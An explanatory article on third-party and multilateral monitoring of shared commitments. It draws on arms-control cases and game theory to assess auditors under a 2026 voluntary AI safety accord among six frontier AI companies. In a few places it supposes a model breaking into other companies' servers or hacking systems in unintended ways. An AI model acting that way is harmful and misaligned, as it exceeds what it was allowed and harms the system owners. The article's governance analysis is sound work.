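# Multilateral third-party monitoring of shared commitments, and its legitimacy

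## What is multilateral third-party monitoring?

Multilateral third-party monitoring is a way of checking whether several states or companies keep their shared commitments, which are promises made in the same terms, whether or not a court could enforce them. A standing international body that none of them controls alone collects evidence on each one. Most of the experience with it comes from arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work for the treaty that bans chemical weapons. The idea is now relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because they too have begun to make shared commitments.

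The newest of these is the September 2026 accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. On 3 December they met the Trump administration's AI task force and set dates for the commitments. Each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to the White House wording quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies also have no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each can choose its own auditor and negotiate its own terms.

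Under the accord, these auditors report to an independent committee of the company's own board. Nobody has settled who checks the auditors, or whether they also have duties to the government, the other five signatories or the public.

### Who does the checking

A party can check itself, and most of the accord works this way. The company runs controls on its models, an internal team makes sure the controls work, and the board committee oversees both.

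A counterpart, meaning another party to the same agreement, can do the monitoring instead. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, using their own satellites and inspectors at each other's sites. The six companies in the accord agreed to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices, but nothing in the accord has them monitor one another.

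A third party can also do the monitoring, meaning someone who is neither the party under examination nor one of its rivals, customers or partners. This excludes some outside evaluators. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outsider with access close to an employee's. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, so Accenture is not a third party in the strict sense.

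These ways of checking can coexist. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, notes that states with good technical means usually keep watching each other even when an international inspectorate exists.

Checkers also differ in what they examine. A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, for instance whether it can break into a computer network. A compliance review examines whether the company follows its own safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold) or some other commitment. Journalists and companies often call both "evaluation", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) does. But an auditor could do either job well without doing the other, and a company might skip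 every test it promised and still have a harmless model. The accord is inconsistent about which kind of check it means. Its September text has the auditor assess whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", which is a compliance review. The December wording has the auditor "monitor model safety", which sounds more like continuous testing of models.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

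Monitoring means collecting evidence over time on whether parties do what they promised. Verification means judging from that evidence whether a specific claim of compliance is true. Arms control specialists often use "verification" for the whole process, and UNIDIR and VERTIC define it that way, treating monitoring as the part that supplies the information. The narrower usage is more useful because different bodies can do the monitoring and the verification.

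Enforcement means penalizing a breach or bringing the offender back into compliance. It is a separate task that verification cannot replace. For example, the preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty runs a large network of seismic and other stations that can detect a nuclear explosion, even though the treaty has never entered into force. If the stations detected one, the commission could do nothing about it. Any follow-up would fall to the UN Security Council or to other states, as EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement* explains.

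Responsibility for judging compliance is usually split between inspectors and member states. Inspectors produce a finding, their stated conclusion on whether a party has complied. The other member states, which have their own interests, vote on whether to formally declare that a state has broken the treaty.

### The five links

Put together, every scheme of this kind needs five things in order, and the failure of any one of them makes the later ones weak or useless. Syria's chemical weapons are a case where all five existed, at least on paper:

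1. A commitment. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under pressure from Russia and the United States.
2. A standard precise enough to test. Syria had to declare its chemical weapons programme to the OPCW and get rid of it under supervision, so any gap in the declaration counted against it.
3. Evidence. One OPCW team compared Syria's declarations with what inspectors found. Another looked into 74 alleged chemical attacks and confirmed 20.
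4. A finding. By February 2025 a further team had held the Syrian government responsible for five of the attacks and Islamic State for one.
5. A response. Member states suspended several of Syria's rights in the organisation, recommended limits on trade in certain chemicals, and took the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

A complete chain does not guarantee success. At the end of 2024, eleven years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors still reported that its declarations were incomplete and inaccurate. But with a complete chain, one can at least see where things went wrong and who was responsible, which is much harder when a link is missing.

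The parts of this chain are fairly uncontroversial among governments. Experts from sixteen countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed by consensus on *Verification in all its aspects, including the role of the United Nations*, a report published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs in 2008. They held that the ability to detect a breach depends partly on how precisely the obligation is worded, and that deterrence needs "clear and assured consequences". They first recommended that states, where circumstances allow, word commitments so that they can be verified.

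A monitor cannot determine whether a company has kept a promise that sets no specific standard. In the accord reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises to "implement robust internal controls" that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as people intend). Suppose one company reviews everything its AI agents do and another reviews one action in ten thousand. Both can call their controls robust. An auditor with perfect access to both companies could describe the difference but could not say that either had broken its promise, because the promise contains no number, method or threshold. More evidence would not solve this problem. The auditor could only give an opinion of the controls, which may be valuable but is not a finding of compliance.

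The negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty chose to ban intermediate-range missiles entirely, partly because a total ban is easier to verify than a small permitted number, since any missile an inspector finds is a violation. The clause in the accord that comes closest to such a ban is the promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A break-in at another company's servers would be fairly good evidence of a violation, though "unintended" leaves room for argument.

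Negotiators sometimes leave details vague at signing because they can't get an agreement any other way, but UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that this may jeopardise the agreement later. The six companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt "minimum internal standards" for their controls. These should help, but "internal" suggests that each company writes its own, so the auditors may end up testing a different promise at each company. The auditors are also due to start a month before the deadline for the standards.

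### Binding and voluntary commitments

A treaty legally binds the states that join it, while a voluntary commitment relies on the signatory's word and the damage to its reputation if it breaks that word. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, and that President Trump described it to reporters as morally binding.

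A promise can be binding even if nobody checks that it is kept. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty with no inspectorate. Its support unit has five core staff, who help with administration and pass on the information that members volunteer. The chain breaks at the third link, evidence. The accord is the reverse case, since it has no legal force but does have six sets of auditors, if the companies do as they said.

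Legal force matters most when the parties respond to a violation. The OPCW's members could suspend Syria's rights because the treaty Syria had joined contains a procedure for doing so. Treaties bind states, but the conventions on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons also require each member to pass national laws that apply to people and companies on its territory. A voluntary pledge that a company makes directly is not backed by such laws.

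Both kinds of commitment cover only those who joined. Inspectors have no legal standing to verify the compliance of a state outside the treaty, and an auditor under the accord has no authority to audit a developer that never signed.

### One state, a few, or many

States can monitor each other's compliance alone, in a small group, or through a multilateral body. In *The Contingent Legitimacy of Multilateralism*, the political scientist Keohane (2006) defines a multilateral organisation as one that is open to all states that meet specified criteria and has public rules that last for a substantial time. This is stricter than common usage, in which "multilateral" often means anything that involves more than two countries. Under Keohane's definition, the number of members matters less than whether other states can join by meeting known conditions.

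Keohane contrasts this with a definition due mainly to John Ruggie, on which multilateralism requires at least three states to act by "generalized principles of conduct", such as a general readiness to return favours over time. Keohane prefers the institutional definition for his purposes because it leaves open whether multilateral bodies promote such norms and whether they deserve their authority. It is also the right definition for judging monitors, because those questions should be settled by evidence. It does not imply that multilateral bodies are independent of politics, since states create them and dominate their decisions.

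By this standard, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a small-group arrangement. Seven states negotiated it, and no other state could join by meeting a published condition. Yet the IAEA, a multilateral body, did the monitoring. A small group can therefore make commitments and have a broader institution check them. This matters for AI, where only a few parties have something to promise.

A third party need not be multilateral. It can be a hired auditor with no other ties to its client, or a group like Landmine Monitor, a global consortium of non-governmental organisations. Landmine Monitor tracks every country's conduct under the treaty banning landmines, whether or not the country has joined, and publishes the results each year. It can speak more freely than an intergovernmental body, but it relies almost entirely on open sources, so its information may be wrong or incomplete. *A Plan to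 Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes an older case from German industry. After a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs, rather than a government, founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and it grew into the inspection system known as TÜV.

Some multilateral bodies do not monitor anything. All UN members belong to the UN Disarmament Commission, which meets every year to discuss disarmament and write reports. In 1988 it agreed on sixteen principles of verification, but it leaves inspections to others.

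### Two senses of legitimacy

A monitor's finding is only useful if people accept it, and they can accept it for good reasons or bad ones. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) says an institution has normative legitimacy when it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and attaching consequences to breaking them. An institution has perceived legitimacy, which the paper calls "sociological", when people widely believe it has that right. Most monitors rule over very little, so the question for them is narrower. It is whether others have reason to accept a finding because of how the monitor works, even when they dislike the result.

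Either kind of legitimacy can exist without the other. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, credit-rating agencies had acceptance without the grounds for it. They had government certification, and lenders and investors relied on their grades. But Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the banks whose loan packages they graded also paid them, and could take their business to a more compliant agency.

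The opposite mismatch appeared in Tunisia after the presidential election of December 2014. In *Who's There?*, Bush and Prather (2018) describe a nationally representative survey in which they told randomly chosen respondents about election observers from the United States, the European Union, the Arab League, the African Union or Tunisia itself. A control group heard nothing about observers. International experts usually rate the kind of work American and European teams do highly, but hearing about those teams did not measurably raise trust in the result. Hearing about the Arab League's observers did raise trust compared with the control group, though the evidence was suggestive rather than firm (p = 0.069, just short of the usual threshold). Critics abroad fault the League for working without a standard method, but a sound method is only part of what gives an observer a right to be believed.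 Tunisians saw the League's observers as relatively capable and unbiased, and that seems to have mattered more than their reputation abroad.

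## Why do parties to a shared promise need someone else to check it?

A party to a shared commitment may want to keep its word but break it anyway because it fears the others will break theirs first, which is called the assurance problem. Suppose two AI companies each promise to hold back new models until they have finished a month of safety tests. Both are better off if both wait than if neither does. But a company that waits alone loses a month of sales and does little for safety, since its rival's untested model is already on the market.

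Suppose that waiting together is worth 4 to each company, rushing together is worth 2, waiting alone is worth 0 and rushing alone is worth 3. If a company thinks its rival will wait with probability q, then waiting is worth 4q and rushing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). Waiting is better only if the company is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will wait too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or an assurance game, as E-International Relations, an academic website, explains. Good enough information about the other side solves the problem, because neither company wants to exploit a faithful partner.

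Now suppose that rushing alone is worth 5, because the company that rushes captures the market. Rushing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Knowing that the rival will wait doesn't give a company a reason to wait, since 5 is more than 4. The companies need a penalty for breaking the promise and a way to find out who broke it. The lawyer Antonia Chayes (2006) describes reassurance and deterrence as the two functions of verification. Reassurance fits the earlier game fairly well, and deterrence fits this one. In practice a party often can't tell which game its rival is playing, so it wants both.

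Governments have the same fear about each other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't trust others to do the same.

*Trust but Verify* (Abbott, 1993) distinguishes verification, in which parties to an agreement seek information from each other, from assurance, in which each party gathers and hands over information about itself. Handing over information takes little effort, but a cheat can file the same report as an honest party.

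A party that sincerely checks its own compliance may still convince nobody else. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence while staying within the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A special legal unit in the Defense Department reviewed each planned test against detailed internal rules. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) says the unit applied these rules conscientiously. But the Pentagon kept the rules secret, and outsiders could not necessarily see the design limits that made a test acceptable. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. AI companies that write their own internal standards could also be disbelieved, however careful they are.

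### How likely must detection be?

Suppose that a party gains g from cheating if nobody notices and loses L if someone catches it, while keeping the promise brings neither gain nor loss. If the probability of detection is p, a cheat can expect (1 − p)g − pL. Keeping the promise is at least as good when that sum is zero or less, which gives the deterrence condition:

p ≥ g / (g + L)

With g = 10 and L = 30, p must be at least 25%. A monitor that catches only one breach in four can therefore still deter breaches if the penalty for those it catches is heavy enough.

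If L is only 2, however, p must be at least 83%, and if L is zero, even certain detection gives a cheat no reason to stop. Sceptics of arms control think L is often small. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, better inspectors alone would not deter much cheating.

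Nobody can look up another party's g or L, so people disagree about how much monitoring is enough. *The politics of verification*, published by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, treats "adequacy" as a political and subjective judgement that technology can do little to settle. US officials in the Carter years used the practical standard of detecting significant evasion in time to respond effectively. The simple formula leaves out timing, but a party caught after it has gained its advantage from cheating may lose very little.

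The detection probability usually depends on how much a monitor can look at. Imagine a party with 100 sites, 5 of them in breach, and an inspector who picks 20 at random and always recognises a breach on arrival. The chance of missing all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 32%

so the inspector finds at least one breach 68% of the time. Inspecting 45 sites raises this to 95%.

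Deterrence alone would take far fewer visits. Six random visits have a 27% chance of finding one of the five sites, which is just enough to deter the party with g = 10 and L = 30. Reassurance takes more because the other parties want to know that there is no breach, not just that a breach would not have been worth the risk.

The chance of detection also depends heavily on how many sites a cheat needs. If one is enough, an inspector who visits 20 of the 100 sites has only a 20% chance of finding it, and would have to visit 95 to have a 95% chance. These figures assume that the party can't predict the visits or clear up before the inspector arrives. If it can, the chance of detection could be close to zero.

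### When the alarm is wrong

Monitors also sometimes accuse honest parties. If 100 of 1,000 parties cheat, a test that catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 10% of honest parties will flag 80 cheats and 90 honest parties. Only 47% of the flagged parties cheated. Honest parties outnumber cheats nine to one, so even a 10% error rate among them produces more false alarms than real catches.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. If an honest party has a probability f of being penalized anyway, it expects to lose fL by behaving well, and the condition becomes p ≥ (g + fL) / (g + L). With f at 10%, the required detection rate in the earlier example rises from 25% to 32.5%. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms deals likewise become harder to sustain as the risk of punishing a compliant state grows.

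If a second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, it flags 64 of the 80 cheats again but only 9 of the 90 honest parties. Of the parties flagged twice, 88% are cheats. However, requiring two alarms lets 36 of the original 100 cheats escape, compared with 20 before. A monitor can reduce this problem by treating the first alarm as a reason to investigate further before it issues a finding. A rival is poorly suited to waiting, since it may gain from the accusation itself, and that is one good reason to give the job to someone else.

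### What inspection gives away

States rarely agree to monitoring, even though it could solve the assurance problem. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection thorough enough to show that a state is keeping its promise may also reveal to a rival how to attack it, or how weak it is.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. In each period the arming succeeds with probability λ, and success is obvious to everyone. If it hasn't succeeded yet, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. The chance that cheating comes to light in any one period is therefore λ + τ(1 − λ), but exposure through success comes too late to prevent the shift in power. A deal has to meet two requirements:

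- Transparency: τ must be high enough to deter cheating. The quicker or more valuable the cheating, the higher this minimum.
- Security: τ must be low enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or out-arm the other.

If the least inspection needed to deter cheating is more than a side can allow without endangering its security, the two sides can't reach a deal. If inspections posed no security risk, the model implies that they could always reach one, however strong the temptation to cheat. With near-perfect monitoring, each side would detect cheating about as soon as it would have detected the same arming without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

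Coe and Vaynman test this on three historical periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to accept inspectors, partly because they would have discovered the "bareness of the cupboard", as the First Lord of the Admiralty described how far its stocks of war material had run down.

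After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept obstructing the most intrusive UN inspections even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. Saddam Hussein's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior US officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

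Baker and colleagues mention that when a party won't cooperate, a monitor could either presume that it is hiding a violation or treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation. After Iraq, the second option looks safer, because nobody has to guess whether the party is hiding something.

The problem is worse when the banned activity is small, quick or easy to mistake for something innocent, because inspectors then have to look in more places, and when valuable secrets are near what they are checking. For example, a ban on producing material for nuclear bombs mostly involves a few large plants, but a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and states don't want to give up the civilian ones. The problem is acute for AI because the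 same chips, and often the same models, do both kinds of work.

Coe and Vaynman provide strong evidence of what officials feared, because much of it comes from internal government papers. Their evidence of how often the trade-off was decisive is weaker. The arms races they studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but all of them also involved other obstacles.

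### A go-between who keeps the secrets

One solution is to reveal whether a party is complying without revealing the evidence behind that finding. The United States and the Soviet Union did something like this in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms, so the negotiators settled for narrower access. At a missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

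A third party can check compliance for a whole agreement. Each party gives it access that it would never give a rival, and the third party tells the others only whether that party has complied. Coe and Vaynman write that, in principle, this avoids the trade-off between proving compliance and revealing secrets. For an AI company, those secrets would include its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its training methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe one technical version, a data centre that all sides trust, where a verifier re-runs part of a developer's declared work without leaking it. They call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

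Third-party monitoring fails if either side stops trusting the monitor. A party may suspect that the monitor would not report cheating by a party it favors. Or it may fear that a rival has spies inside the monitoring body, as the United States reportedly had in the UN commission that inspected Iraq. A monitor with poor security can therefore endanger the party it inspects even if the monitor is honest.

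Secrecy also has a drawback that better security can't remove. If the monitor publishes only "compliant" or "not compliant", outsiders can't tell whether an alarm is among the 47% that are right or the 53% that are wrong. Publishing its methods and known error rates would help, and would probably not expose anyone's secrets. But the other parties would still have to trust its finding in the particular case.

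### Do parties break promises on purpose?

The deterrence condition assumes that a party weighs gains against losses and then decides. Chayes and Chayes think this is usually wrong and that states seldom set out to violate a treaty. In their view, states more often fall short because the text is ambiguous, because they lack the money, skills or administration to do what they promised, or because the change takes time and a check at one moment finds it incomplete.

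Chayes and Chayes give the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which required its members to report their use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Four years later only about half had reported in full. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help, so threatening them would not have produced the data. Chayes and Chayes also argue that an agreement can survive a fair amount of non-compliance, much as most American communities tolerate drivers who go ten miles an hour over the limit. Some violations are deliberate. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia plainly broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but years of argument got the Soviet Union to admit the breach and agree to remove the radar, and the treaty stayed in force throughout.

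On this view, parties need dispute settlement, practical help and openness much more than punishment. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that they start from an assumption. They say nobody can measure the general level of compliance with treaties, although many scholars believe it is high. Simmons notes in a review of the field that even some leading realists, who see states as driven by power and interest, would concede that compliance is fairly widespread.

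Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but doubt that it proves much, because states tend to make promises that they can keep without much enforcement. They give the analogy of a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, finds no more wrong notes at its concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

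On this argument, we should ask how deep a promise is, meaning how far it makes a party depart from what it would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues model two states that start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. A 5% cut holds if each state can expect two periods of retaliation for cheating, but even the threat of endless retaliation can't sustain a cut larger than about 37%. Under the deterrence condition, deeper promises also require more detection. If a deeper promise raises the gain from cheating (g) from 10 to 30 while the loss from being caught (L) stays at 30, the required detection rate doubles to 50%.

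Their historical evidence is mixed but mostly supports their argument. SALT II allowed the superpowers' total nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, so complying with it was not hard. Most cuts in ozone-damaging emissions came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. When trade rules became more demanding in the 1990s, governments also made retaliation against violators much easier to authorise. The naval treaties between the wars did require real restraint, and several signatories cheated. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. This cheating also qualifies Coe and Vaynman's claim that warships were easy to monitor, because spies could count ships but were much worse at estimating their weight.

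Downs and colleagues admit that the missile treaty of 1987 and the later cuts in long-range nuclear weapons were deep and had no formal enforcement. They suspect the Soviet Union's political collapse made those cuts easier than they looked. That explanation is plausible, but it shows that their measure of depth relies heavily on guessing what states would otherwise have done.

The selection argument is hard to answer, and it applies directly to AI. If six companies promise "robust" controls and every auditor reports full compliance, the companies may have changed nothing. Of the explanations Chayes and Chayes give for breaches, lack of money hardly applies to these companies, but ambiguity and lack of know-how do. A developer may sincerely promise that its models won't break into other people's computers, yet not know how to guarantee it. A monitor therefore has to find out whether a breach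 happened and why.

Better wording can sometimes make it matter less whether parties break a rule through confusion or by cheating. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but compliance was poor because nobody could easily measure what a captain released in mid-ocean. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which any port official could see. This rule left little room for confusion and almost no chance of cheating unnoticed, and compliance rose to nearly 100%.

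### Who has a reason to look?

Someone still has to want the information enough to collect it. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asks two questions about any agreement. Do governments want to protect the people or states that a breach would hurt? And can those victims easily notice the breach and tell who caused it? The answers go a long way towards explaining who does the monitoring:

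| | Victims can easily spot a breach | Victims cannot easily spot it |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments want to protect them** | Victims complain and their governments take up the case (trade) | A treaty organisation does the monitoring (nuclear non-proliferation, International Monetary Fund lending) |
| **Governments do not** | Victims and campaign groups share the work (human rights) | Campaign groups do most of it (many environmental treaties) |

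Trade agreements need few inspectors because an exporter that loses sales to an illegal barrier will complain. Dai calls this a "fire alarm", a term from research on how the US Congress relies on citizens and interest groups to report misbehaving agencies instead of watching every agency itself. No one raises such an alarm about a secret weapons programme until it is too late, so states pay for inspectors. For this reason, Dai warns against copying nuclear-style inspection into agreements where governments have little interest in knowing whether others comply.

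Some breaches of the September 2026 accord would be easier for outsiders to detect than others. If a company's model breaks into someone else's servers, the servers' owner has a motive to complain and may well have the evidence. If a company skips a safety test or lets its internal controls lapse, outsiders, including the other five signatories, are unlikely to notice. Monitoring that relies on complaints could cover some of the hacking clause, but someone has to inspect the companies to check that they are keeping their promise of robust controls.

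Funding the monitor is a further problem, because every party benefits from its work and each would prefer that the others pay. Dai's solution is that a few states may care enough to pay the whole cost themselves, but then the states that don't pay may be less willing to accept the monitor's findings.

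## Why might a multilateral body's findings be more legitimate than one state's?

In January 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, pollsters asked Canadians whom they would believe if the United Nations and the Bush administration disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Two-thirds chose the UN, according to Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs*. Washington had far more satellites and spies, so the respondents presumably had some reason other than the UN's ability to gather intelligence. There are at least five arguments for preferring the multilateral body, some much better than others.

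### No judge in its own case

The oldest argument is about impartiality:

1. A judge with a stake in the answer has a reason to give that answer whether or not it is true.
2. A state that checks itself or a rival has such a stake.
3. A multilateral body has none.
4. So others have more reason to accept the body's finding than the state's.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the third is false as it stands. Multilateral bodies consist of states, which bring their own interests. Keohane thinks that bargaining, concealment and even deception outweigh any objective search for knowledge at the UN. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's research, which found that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund treated borrowers with rich and powerful patrons more leniently than its own lending standards allowed.

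In Thompson's more defensible version of the third premise, a body is neutral when its members have varied interests and are fairly representative of the world's states. Each member may be biased, but their biases favor different answers, and no single member can dictate the result.

A diverse membership doesn't correct a bias that all the members share. Keohane notes that UN members and agencies often have strong incentives to play down emerging threats. If every member of a treaty body wants the treaty to survive, the body may be slow to find a serious breach.

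The argument supports any honest outsider with no stake in the answer, such as an auditor or a campaign group, as much as it supports a multilateral body, and perhaps more.

### A say for those who are bound

The argument from consent applies more specifically to multilateral bodies. People have a reason to accept the results of a procedure they agreed to and helped shape. States choose to join a multilateral body and vote on its rules, so they have a reason to accept its findings that they don't have for accepting a rival's accusation.

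Buchanan and Keohane call this a content-independent reason, meaning a reason to comply with a rule whatever one thinks of the rule. A club member who agreed to the club's rules has such a reason. Similarly, a state can have a reason to accept a monitor's finding whether or not it likes the finding. A state that agreed to an inspection method before it knew the results is in a weak position to reject the method afterwards.

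Buchanan and Keohane nevertheless reject state consent as the test of legitimacy. Many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights, so their consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Weak states often have little choice about joining. A country that stays out of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, is at a serious disadvantage. Even in a democracy, so many steps separate voters from international officials that the voters' consent means little.

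In "The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions", Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. They make this a presumption rather than a strict requirement because a democracy fighting an unjust war shouldn't be able to delegitimise the body that tries to restrain it by withdrawing its consent.

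A vote also doesn't guarantee influence. Keohane points out that small states may lack the staff to analyse a complex issue, or may not dare to defy a powerful neighbour or creditor. On this view, the UN is too inclusive of states but doesn't adequately include people who live under authoritarian governments. In AI, companies or governments might similarly consent to a monitor on behalf of a public that has never heard of it.

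### What approval tells outsiders

Thompson's own argument depends much less on fairness. Powerful states often ask international organisations to approve their wars even though they don't need the help. Thompson argues that they do this because approval carries information, since a body with diverse members would not approve just anything.

The idea comes from research on the US Congress. The rest of Congress learns more from a committee's endorsement of a bill when the committee's members are varied and representative than when they all want the same thing. Thompson applies this to the UN Security Council, whose fifteen members come from different regions. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). An ad hoc coalition is more like a committee whose members all want the same thing, because a state joins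 only if it already agrees.

A simple calculation shows how this could work for a monitor. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a country has broken its promise. A hostile rival would accuse it 95% of the time if it were guilty and 60% of the time if it were innocent. A mixed body is more cautious and would accuse it 70% of the time if it were guilty and 5% if it were innocent.

| | Chance of guilt after an accusation | Chance of guilt if there is no accusation |
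|---|---|---|
| **Hostile rival** | 40% | 5% |
| **Mixed body** | 86% | 12% |

The rival catches more breaches than the mixed body, but its accusations are much weaker evidence. Its silence, however, is stronger evidence of compliance, because if even a hostile rival can find nothing to complain about, the country is probably innocent. So one state's finding can sometimes deserve more trust than a multilateral body's if it goes against that state's interests.

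According to Thompson, a powerful state that works through a neutral body sends information to two audiences. Foreign leaders want to know how far the state intends to go. Working through the body limits the state's freedom of action, requires bargaining, causes delay and exposes the state to scrutiny. A state with aggressive plans would be less willing to accept these burdens, so accepting them reassures foreign leaders. Foreign publics want to know whether the policy is justified, and since few people have time to study it, they use the body's approval as a shortcut.

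The main evidence is the 1990–91 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait. The United States obtained twelve Security Council resolutions, the last of which authorised force, and almost forty countries contributed personnel. The French president, François Mitterrand, thought the war was already lawful as collective self-defence but still wanted a resolution. He told the US secretary of state that "fifty-five million French people are not international lawyers". President George H. W. Bush later cited the limits of the UN mandate as a reason for not marching on Baghdad.

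This is good evidence that leaders believed approval would help them, but weaker evidence of why it helps. Thompson admits that approval would have mostly the same visible effects whether it worked by conveying information or through belief in the UN's authority, and calls the evidence on public opinion indirect but suggestive. The case is also about permission to fight rather than a finding of fact, though there is a close parallel. A state that takes its allegation to inspectors it doesn't control risks being contradicted, and a state that doubts its own evidence has more reason to avoid that risk.

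### Borrowed authority

According to Keohane, the political scientist Inis Claude argued in the 1960s that the UN has a political function of "collective legitimation". States want other states to approve of what they do, and an organisation that includes nearly all states can give or withhold that approval in a way that no single government can.

Thompson draws on Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's work on the independence of international organisations. Abbott and Snidal describe how states can pool their resources and authority in an organisation, which then acts in its own name. They use the term "laundering" for acts that would be unacceptable from one state but become acceptable when an independent organisation performs them. For example, a government may accept economic conditions from the IMF that it could not be seen to accept from Washington.

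Approval by many states does seem to be valued and to make an act easier to accept, but this shows only that the organisation is perceived as legitimate, not that it is legitimate. Laundering a policy through the organisation works equally well whether the policy is good or bad. States seeking the Security Council's support have also offered side-payments and other concessions to get it, so a vote may partly reflect how much the sponsor was willing to offer.

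If one state supplies nearly all the intelligence behind a monitor's finding, publishing it under the monitor's name hides where the accusation came from. Whether the monitor is honestly pooling intelligence or disguising one state's claim as its own depends mostly on whether it could check the intelligence independently and reject it.

### Obedience without force

Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* distinguishes three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, self-interest, and a belief that the rule is legitimate and ought to be obeyed. It argues that scholars of international relations readily accept the first two but have no good reason to rule out the third, which they accept when they study a single country.

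People may follow a rule out of fear, out of self-interest, or because they believe in it. Relying on fear takes a lot of surveillance, and people stop complying when nobody is looking. Relying on self-interest requires someone to keep the incentives right. People who believe in a rule follow it partly because they have come to want to. If a multilateral body inspires more of this belief than a single state does, it can get the same compliance with less force.

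The deterrence condition from the previous section can include this. Suppose that a party that believes in the rule suffers an internal cost c when it breaks it, caught or not. It will then keep its promise if

p ≥ (g − c) / (g + L)

A monitor must catch 25% of breaches to deter a state that gains 10 from a breach (g), loses 30 if caught (L) and does not believe in the rule (c = 0). If the state's belief in the rule raises c to 4, the monitor needs to catch only 15%.

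It is hard to show that c is more than zero. Hurd concedes that nobody can see inside an actor's head, and looks for cases that fear and self-interest explain badly. The main one is sovereignty, since states mostly take for granted that they shouldn't seize each other's territory or run each other's affairs. That norm is old and deep, and a new monitoring body could not expect comparable acceptance for decades, if ever.

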